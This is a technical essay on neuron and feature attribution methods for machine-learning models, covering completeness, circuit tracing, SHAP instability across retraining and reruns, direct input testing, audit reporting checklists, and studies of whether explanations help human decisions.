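If everything that reaches the output passes through one layer, the attributions of that layer's neurons sum to $f(x) - f(x')$ by the chain rule. For example, a network can compute the firm's spending as $ab = \frac{1}{4}\bigl[(a+b)^2 - (a-b)^2\bigr]$. One layer computes $a+b$ and $a-b$, the next squares them, and the output is a quarter of the difference between the squares.

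| Layer | Attributions | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs $a$ and $b$ | 2 and 3 | 5 |
| $a+b$ and $a-b$ | 5.25 and −0.25 | 5 |
| Their squares | 5.25 and −0.25 | 5 |

The attributions at every layer sum to the whole change of 5, and this would be true even of a layer that merely copied its inputs. The sum therefore can't show which layer computed the change.

Attributions to only some of a model's neurons need not add up to the total change in output. In today's language models, each layer adds its result to a running state, so information can bypass the layer's neurons. For example, if the shipping cost of $5a$ bypasses the neurons that compute spending, those neurons account for only 5 of the 10 by which the output rises.

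*Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes conductance as arguably the most principled version, but notes that recent benchmarks use others. One popular variant averages the slope and then multiplies it by the neuron's total change. If the neuron changes unevenly, the resulting attributions may not add up to the total change in output. For example, if a neuron's value is $x^2$, the output is the square of that value, and $x$ rises from 0 to 1, conductance gives the neuron the full change of 1, while the variant gives it 2/3. Another variant moves one neuron at a time and holds the rest fixed, which loses completeness, as Sequential Integrated Gradients does.

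### Dividing a probability between layers

Nguyen divides the total among layers instead of within one. The method converts the running state after each chosen layer into a probability, as if the model stopped there. Each layer's share is the rise since the previous chosen layer, so the intermediate probabilities cancel when the shares are added. When a small Llama model completes "Hanoi" with "anoi", layer 16 gets 0.59 of the probability, and layers 14 and 15 get 0.18 and 0.19.

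Each layer's share is only the difference between two readings, so the integral adds nothing, as Nguyen more or less concedes. The shares also depend on which layers the user lists, since a listed layer gets the credit for any unlisted ones just below it. They show where the answer becomes readable, not where the model worked it out. For example, an early layer may retrieve a fact that only later layers turn into a readable answer. Nguyen argues that the shares cannot both sum exactly and measure each layer's total effect, and proposes testing the method by disabling layers.

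### Tracing a model's internal steps

In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) from the AI company Anthropic trace how a model gets from a prompt to its next token. Single neurons often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers train millions of substitute units that each tend to respond to one recognisable thing, such as numbers ending in 6. For each prompt, they draw a graph whose connections show how much each unit contributes to later units and to the output.

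On its own, the best substitute for a small model predicted the same next token as the original for only half of the test prompts. The graph therefore includes error nodes for whatever the units fail to reproduce. These nodes feed into later units but have no inputs or interpretation themselves. The method also freezes the model's attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens it draws on. With these fixed, units affect each other linearly, so each unit's input is exactly the sum of its incoming connections, and the method does not require choosing a path or an order.

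The sum therefore balances even when the explanation is poor. When the prompt was a garbled request for malware, almost all the nodes for the garbled words were error nodes, so the graph could not show why the model refused. In a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traced the answer "B" back to the token "B" in the list of options. It left out how the model picked out 1945 as the right year, because that step happened in the frozen attention patterns.

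Ameisen and colleagues measure the remainder with two scores, which *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) defines. The completeness score is the fraction of the nodes' inputs, weighted by their influence on the output, that does not come from error nodes. The replacement score is the fraction of the paths from the prompt to the output that avoid error nodes. One example graph scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement. Both scores measure how much of the computation has an interpretation, whereas the completeness axiom requires that attributions add up.

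Researchers then check the graphs by intervening in the original model. In the sum 36 + 59, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the units for numbers ending in 6, and the model answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last column. Reversing the units for 9 gave 91, although the same logic predicts 92. Across many pairs of units, the influence in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of switching off the earlier unit. The match was good one layer after an intervention but much worse after many layers.

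Arora and colleagues trace neurons directly, so they need no substitute and have no such error nodes. Their method, RelP, treats each nonlinear step as a fixed multiplier for the given text, but a multiplication remains inside each layer. Multiplying each value by its slope counts a product twice. For the firm's spending of 2 × 3 with a baseline of zero, each feature gets 6, for a total of 12 instead of 6. RelP halves the slopes, which gives each feature 3 and restores completeness. This takes one backward pass through the network, while their version of Integrated Gradients takes ten.

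The selected neurons are tested by replacing all other neurons with their average values and checking whether the model still prefers, say, "are" to "is" after "The parents". Keeping about 200 neurons chosen by RelP left this preference almost unchanged. Integrated Gradients needed more neurons to achieve the same result.

Another of their examples asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They kept 257 neurons that each received at least 0.5% of the total, so together these neurons received at least 128%. The sum can exceed 100% because credit passes through successive layers and negative attributions offset some of it, so percentages from different layers do not add up to a share of the output. Suppressing the neurons for Texas made the model name other states' capitals. But changing a group of neurons for the general concept of a state did not change the model's top answer,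 although these neurons had also passed the attribution threshold.

Other recent work also separates the two kinds of check. *DifFRACT* (2026), which traces an image generator, reports the error in the sums separately from how well the graph predicts the original model's behaviour. *The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) uses attributions only to pick candidate neurons for causal tests. All 18 neurons in its final circuit ranked in the top 35 under both RelP and Integrated Gradients.

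### Is completeness worth requiring?

Researchers who study models' internals disagree about this. Apollo Research's *Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, defends Integrated Gradients as a measure of how strongly features in neighbouring layers interact. It adds to the usual axioms a requirement that attributions behave sensibly when we describe a layer in different coordinates. If we rotate the axes until one points along the layer's activity, that axis should get all the credit, because the activity along the others is zero. The post argues that only the straight-line path satisfies this requirement. But its argument relies on the 2017 claim that only path methods satisfy the other axioms, which Lundstrom and colleagues showed is false without a further axiom.

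Two people debated completeness in the discussion below the post, neither very confidently. The sceptic wrote that we do not need completeness and that no sensible method achieves it, and saw no reason to care about a model's slope at the baseline. The defender replied that attributions should be properly normalised and that unbounded numbers hardly count as attributions.

The sceptic is right about methods that change one part at a time, but extending the claim to every method means rejecting both the Shapley value and Integrated Gradients. The defender's argument is weaker than it looks because completeness fixes only the sum of the shares. Individual shares can still be large and opposite in sign, like the 77.5 and −72.5 in the buggy spending example.

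Apollo Research itself gives up completeness when it combines attributions across many inputs. It takes their root mean square, so +3 on one input and −3 on another count as a strength of 3 instead of 0. The post's practical argument for Integrated Gradients is speed when measuring all the connections between two layers, and this speed doesn't depend on completeness either.

Arora and colleagues report a benchmark suggesting that completeness is not needed for finding important components. It scores how far a selected part of the model departs from the whole model's behaviour, so lower is better. Averaged over five tasks, RelP scored 0.08, and so did a method that multiplies each change by a single slope and does not generally satisfy completeness. A variant of Integrated Gradients scored 0.10, and random selection scored 0.74. Completeness matters more for claims that a neuron supplied,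 say, 10% of a logit. Even then, the percentage is meaningful only if the report specifies the layer whose neurons make up the other 90%.

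## What else must an auditor check?

An auditor who has settled the output, the baseline and the value function still has an explanation of only one trained model. When a company retrains the model, the new version can make nearly the same predictions from different features, so its attributions change even though nothing about the customers has changed.

### Retraining the model

Suppose the firm's records again list the price in both euros and cents, and random choices in training decide which column the model uses. Marginal SHAP gives that column the price's whole share of 3. It can therefore rank the two columns in opposite orders for two versions of the model that make the same predictions.

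Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, turn this into a theorem. They rank features by overall importance, for example by the average size of their SHAP values over many inputs, and consider three properties of a ranking:

- It is faithful to a model if it never contradicts the order of the features' importance in that model.
- It is stable if it is the same for every model that training could produce.
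- It is decisive if, for every two features, it places one above the other.

(They call a decisive ranking "complete", which is unrelated to attributions adding up.) Suppose training can produce one model that relies more on euros and another that relies more on cents. A decisive ranking must put one column first, say euros. If the ranking is also stable, it puts euros first for both models, so it is unfaithful to the model that relies more on cents. Therefore, no ranking can be decisive, stable and faithful.

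This proof depends almost entirely on the assumption that two models can disagree. Caraker and colleagues argue that the assumption holds whenever two correlated features play interchangeable roles in the data and the training procedure has no built-in preference between them. Correlation alone is not enough, as they found when they trained 50 models on breast tumour measurements with different random seeds, the numbers that fix the random choices in training. Two size measurements with a correlation of 0.98 had a flip rate of 48%, close to the 50% expected by chance. Two other measurements with a correlation of 0.82 had a flip rate of only 2%, because one of them clearly mattered more.

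To see how common the problem is, they trained 20 models on each of 77 public data sets. They called a data set unstable if any two features with a correlation above 0.5 swapped places in more than 10% of the models. Of the 77 data sets, 52 (68%) were unstable. The rate was 93% among data sets with at least 20 features and 35% among those with fewer. Most of the data sets come from a benchmark collection, which may not resemble the data that companies use. A single unstable pair is also enough to make a data set count as unstable, even if both features matter little.

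Caraker and colleagues call 68% a conservative lower bound, because 20 models often fail to reveal a pair with a true flip rate of 10%. They put the chance of detecting such a pair at 32% in one place and about 60% in another. The binomial distribution gives 32% if at least three of the 20 models must disagree with the rest, as "more than 10%" requires, and 61% if two are enough. But false positives also occur. A pair with a true flip rate of 5% crosses the threshold about 8% of the time, so a data set with hundreds of correlated pairs can easily include some that cross it by chance. The 68% could therefore be too high or too low.

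The effect on individual customers can be large. Caraker and colleagues simulated 10,000 loan applications with five correlated income features, such as salary and bonus, and trained 25 models. Of the 6,602 rejected applicants, 43% would get a different main reason for the rejection depending on which model the lender used. Each reason could still be accurate for the model that produced it.

They also conclude that a SHAP audit for proxies of a protected attribute is a coin toss when the proxy is correlated with a legitimate feature of similar importance. That conclusion is too strong for an audit of a model already in use. If SHAP ranks the postcode third for one model and eighth for its retrained successor, the two models use the postcode differently, and each audit can be right about its own model. The conclusion does apply to claims about how the lender's models behave in general, or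 about next year's version.

### Averaging over 25 models

One remedy is to train about 25 models with different seeds, average each feature's importance over them, and report a tie when two features' averages differ by less than about two standard errors. In the price example, if half the models use one column and half use the other, both columns get an average importance of 1.5. The company keeps using its original model and uses the others only to test the explanation.

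In one set of simulations, averaging 25 models brought the flip rate below 1%. In another, it reduced the rate from 16–19% to 3–4%. The two tumour measurements were harder to separate. Their flip rate was still 30% with 25 models and reached zero only with 50. That zero is weak evidence because the experiment had only 50 models to draw on, and Caraker and colleagues' formula for the number of models needed gives about 120.

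The averaged attributions also no longer account for the deployed model's prediction. Suppose two versions of an insurer's model both start from an average premium of 500 euros, and the first charges a customer 620 euros while the second charges 600. By completeness, the attributions sum to 120 for the first model and 100 for the second, so the averaged attributions sum to 110, which matches neither model. Averaging the sizes of the attributions and ignoring their signs, as Caraker and colleagues do, need not give a sum of 110. An auditor therefore needs the deployed model's attributions to explain the customer's premium, and the averages to judge whether the ranking would hold after retraining.

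Caraker and colleagues argue that the conditional value function does not solve the problem when two features have equal effects on the outcome. Their experiment is weak evidence for this, because it tested the SHAP package's "interventional" mode, which uses the marginal value function. For exact copies, such as the two price columns, the conditional value function does solve the problem, because it gives both columns the same share whichever one the model uses. With imperfect copies, two models that rely on different columns make slightly different predictions on real data, so their conditional attributions can still differ.

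### Rerunning the explanation

Attributions can change even if nobody retrains the model. Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, reran SHAP on the same model and input, drawing a new background of 100 rows each time. For one rejected loan application, the top three features were the credit amount, the number of existing credit lines and the length of the loan in one run, and savings, the current account and credit history in another. The model's prediction was confident and identical in both runs.

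Hwang and colleagues compared the effects of rerunning SHAP and retraining the model on four data sets. Rerunning SHAP caused more disagreement on the two with about 45,000 rows each, while retraining generally caused more on the two with fewer than 1,000 rows. Caraker and colleagues' results on the 569 tumour records fit this pattern. Across 20 retrained neural networks, 87% of feature pairs were unstable. When they kept one network and reran Kernel SHAP with new sets of 50 background rows, 11% of pairs were unstable, and with 200 rows only 4% were. Using more background rows therefore reduces the instability from rerunning SHAP but not the instability from retraining.

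Hwang and colleagues found that the overall distance between two lists of attributions, the usual measure of change, can be small even when a different feature comes first. They also found that replacing the random background rows with a few typical ones, chosen by a clustering algorithm, made the results steadier but could move them far from the result for the full training data. An auditor who gets the same numbers twice should therefore also compare them with a run on a much larger background.

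### When methods disagree

*The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) compared six explanation methods on four data sets and eight models and found that they often disagreed about the same prediction. Of the practitioners interviewed for the paper, 84% had encountered the problem in their daily work, and there seemed to be no principled way to resolve it. Sarpong and Commey report that the median rank correlation between two methods was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

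Much of this disagreement is unsurprising, because the methods often measure different things. Sarpong and Commey suggest that, before treating a disagreement as real, an auditor check that both methods explain the same output in terms of the same features, use the same baseline, and treat missing features in the same way. They also suggest comparing each result with a longer, more precise run to rule out sampling error.

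Some disagreements remain after all three checks. For example, when a model outputs the minimum of two features, Integrated Gradients and the Shapley value can divide the change in output differently between the features, even with the same baseline. The auditor can then report that the split depends on the method but the total does not. Agreement between methods also proves little, because SHAP and Integrated Gradients can give identical attributions when both use an unsuitable baseline.

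Kumar and colleagues warn that a company under audit can also make attributions look harmless while their sum stays exact, so the auditor should control the background data.

### Asking the model directly

An auditor can find out how the model would respond to a change by running it on changed inputs. The lender's applicant with an income of 30,000 euros could not tell from the attribution whether a raise would help, but the auditor can find out by running the model at 25,000 and 35,000 euros.

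The auditor first has to specify which feature changes, how far, what happens to the other features, and how large a change in the output counts. For example, the auditor might ask whether the score moves by at least 5 points for any income between 30,000 and 35,000 euros if nothing else changes. The auditor then runs the model on many incomes in that range and records the outputs.

Bilodeau and colleagues, whose theorem shows that attributions can do no better than guessing here, prove that a test of this kind works. They need one assumption, that the output never changes faster than a known rate $L$. The test draws $n$ random values of the feature from a range of width $\delta$ and reports that the model responds if the output ever moves. If the model is completely flat over the range, the test always says so, which means its specificity is 1. If the output moves by at least $\varepsilon$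 somewhere in the range, the probability of detecting it is

$$\text{sensitivity} = 1 - \left(1 - \frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\right)^n.$$

Suppose $L = 1$, the range has width 0.05 and a change of 0.01 in the output counts. If the output has moved by 0.01 at some point, it cannot return to its original value within 0.01 on either side, so it differs over a stretch of 0.02, which is 40% of the range. Each random value has a 40% chance of landing there, and the chance that all five miss is $0.6^5$, or about 8%. The sensitivity with five runs is therefore about 92%.

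Bilodeau and colleagues describe the test as reporting only changes larger than $\varepsilon$, but it would then miss a change that peaks at exactly $\varepsilon$. To guarantee that it detects every change that reaches $\varepsilon$, the test has to report any change at all. If the model's response stays below $\varepsilon$, the guarantee does not apply, and the test may or may not report the change.

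The cost rises steeply when several features can change together. Bilodeau and colleagues give the example of ten pixels that might contain a watermark, for which roughly 20,000 runs give a sensitivity of over 90%. If each extra feature multiplies the chance of a hit by 0.4, the numbers are:

| Features changed together | Runs for a sensitivity of 90% |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5 |
| 2 | 14 |
| 5 | 224 |
| 10 | about 22,000 |
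| 20 | about 209 million |

These numbers apply when the largest change lies well inside the range. If it lies at the edge, half of the 0.02 stretch falls outside, and a single feature needs 11 runs instead of 5. By the same reasoning, ten features with the largest change in a corner need about a thousand times as many runs as the table shows.

Testing ten features one at a time needs only 50 runs, but it can miss joint effects, such as a penalty that remains when an applicant corrects only one of two bad features. An auditor who knows that the model has no joint effects can safely test each feature alone. Otherwise the auditor has to test a few combinations of features that matter for the question.

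Direct tests that change one feature and keep the rest fixed can also create off-distribution inputs, as the marginal version of SHAP does. The results of direct tests describe the model, not the world. They also do not divide a total among the features, so an auditor who must account for all 120 euros of a customer's premium above the average still needs attributions.

### What a report should state

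Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that use attributions. Several items are choices that a sum check cannot verify: the output, the features, the baseline, the value function and the path or sampling method. The checklist also includes the size of the approximation error and the random seeds. Those seeds are for sampling the attributions, so an auditor should add a separate entry for retraining. The table gives an example of a short report on the 620-euro premium, with invented details.

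| Item | Example |
|---|---|
| Output and scale | Yearly premium in euros |
| Features | The 12 answers on the application form |
| Baseline | 1,000 customers drawn at random by the auditor, with an average premium of 500 euros |
| Value function | Marginal |
| Path or order | All orders of the features, equally weighted |
| Estimator and error | Kernel SHAP, five runs; the postcode's share varied between 38 and 42 euros |
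| Stability across retraining | 25 models; postcode and distance driven often swapped places, so the report lists them as tied |
| Claim | The shares divide the 120 euros above the average premium. They do not show what the customer would pay after moving. |

The last row matters most to a reader who sees only the numbers. Sarpong and Commey ask authors to name the known problems that apply to their setting, such as correlated features. With a plain statement of the claim, the reader also learns which conclusions to avoid. When features swap places, Caraker and colleagues suggest reporting them as a correlated group, giving the estimated flip rate, and treating them as interchangeable.

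The checklist also covers which axioms the method satisfies. This is less informative for SHAP than it sounds, because SHAP satisfies the same axioms for every value function, including an unsuitable one. A more useful item is a sanity check that replaces a network's trained weights with random ones. The attributions should then change substantially, since the network has lost what it learned. Sarpong and Commey note that passing is necessary but not sufficient, because a method can pass and still be useless for the task.

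### Do people decide better with SHAP values?

Studies of users often measure whether people like an explanation. In *Prescribing a dose of transparency*, an interview study, heart specialists and other clinicians mostly praised SHAP charts as quick to read. One was pleased that the top feature matched their own first guess, and another admitted not knowing what a SHAP value was. A chart that confirms expectations is reassuring, but a doctor learns more from one that exposes a faulty model. Experts in *The explanation dialogues* (2025), who judged explanations against EU data-protection law, were more divided. Some found the SHAP plot "somewhat useful", and two thought it could mislead.

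*Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) studied people's decisions with and without Shapley value explanations. Its 37 participants, who included professional fraud analysts, reviewed 3,735 cases in total from four public data sets and one data set of real financial transactions. Some cases had no explanation, and others had one of eight versions of the Shapley value, which filled in missing features in different ways. Participants marked each case as risky or not and rated their confidence.

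None of the eight versions made the decisions more accurate, but explanations consistently made participants more confident. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues warn that this could encourage automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. They also found that common technical measures of explanation quality, including faithfulness to the model, did not predict how clear people found an explanation or how confident it made them. The checklist includes a measure of this kind, but a good score on it is not evidence that the explanation will help an analyst.

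A study of doctors' prescribing, *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, found that adding a list of important features did not make participants significantly more likely to follow the AI's suggestion. Several participants said the listed features were not medically plausible. Following the AI more often would not necessarily have been an improvement, since its suggestions could be wrong.

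Explanations can improve decisions in some tasks. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalysed two earlier experiments, neither of them specific to SHAP. In one, people tried to spot deceptive texts, and all three types of explanation reliably made them more accurate. In the other, people judged whether a text was positive or negative, and explanations hardly helped because they gave people little useful information they didn't already have. The paper recommends first having a sample of people do the task without explanations, then choosing explanations that supply what they missed. An auditor could use the same pilot to learn how accurate a bank's analysts are before they see a SHAP chart.
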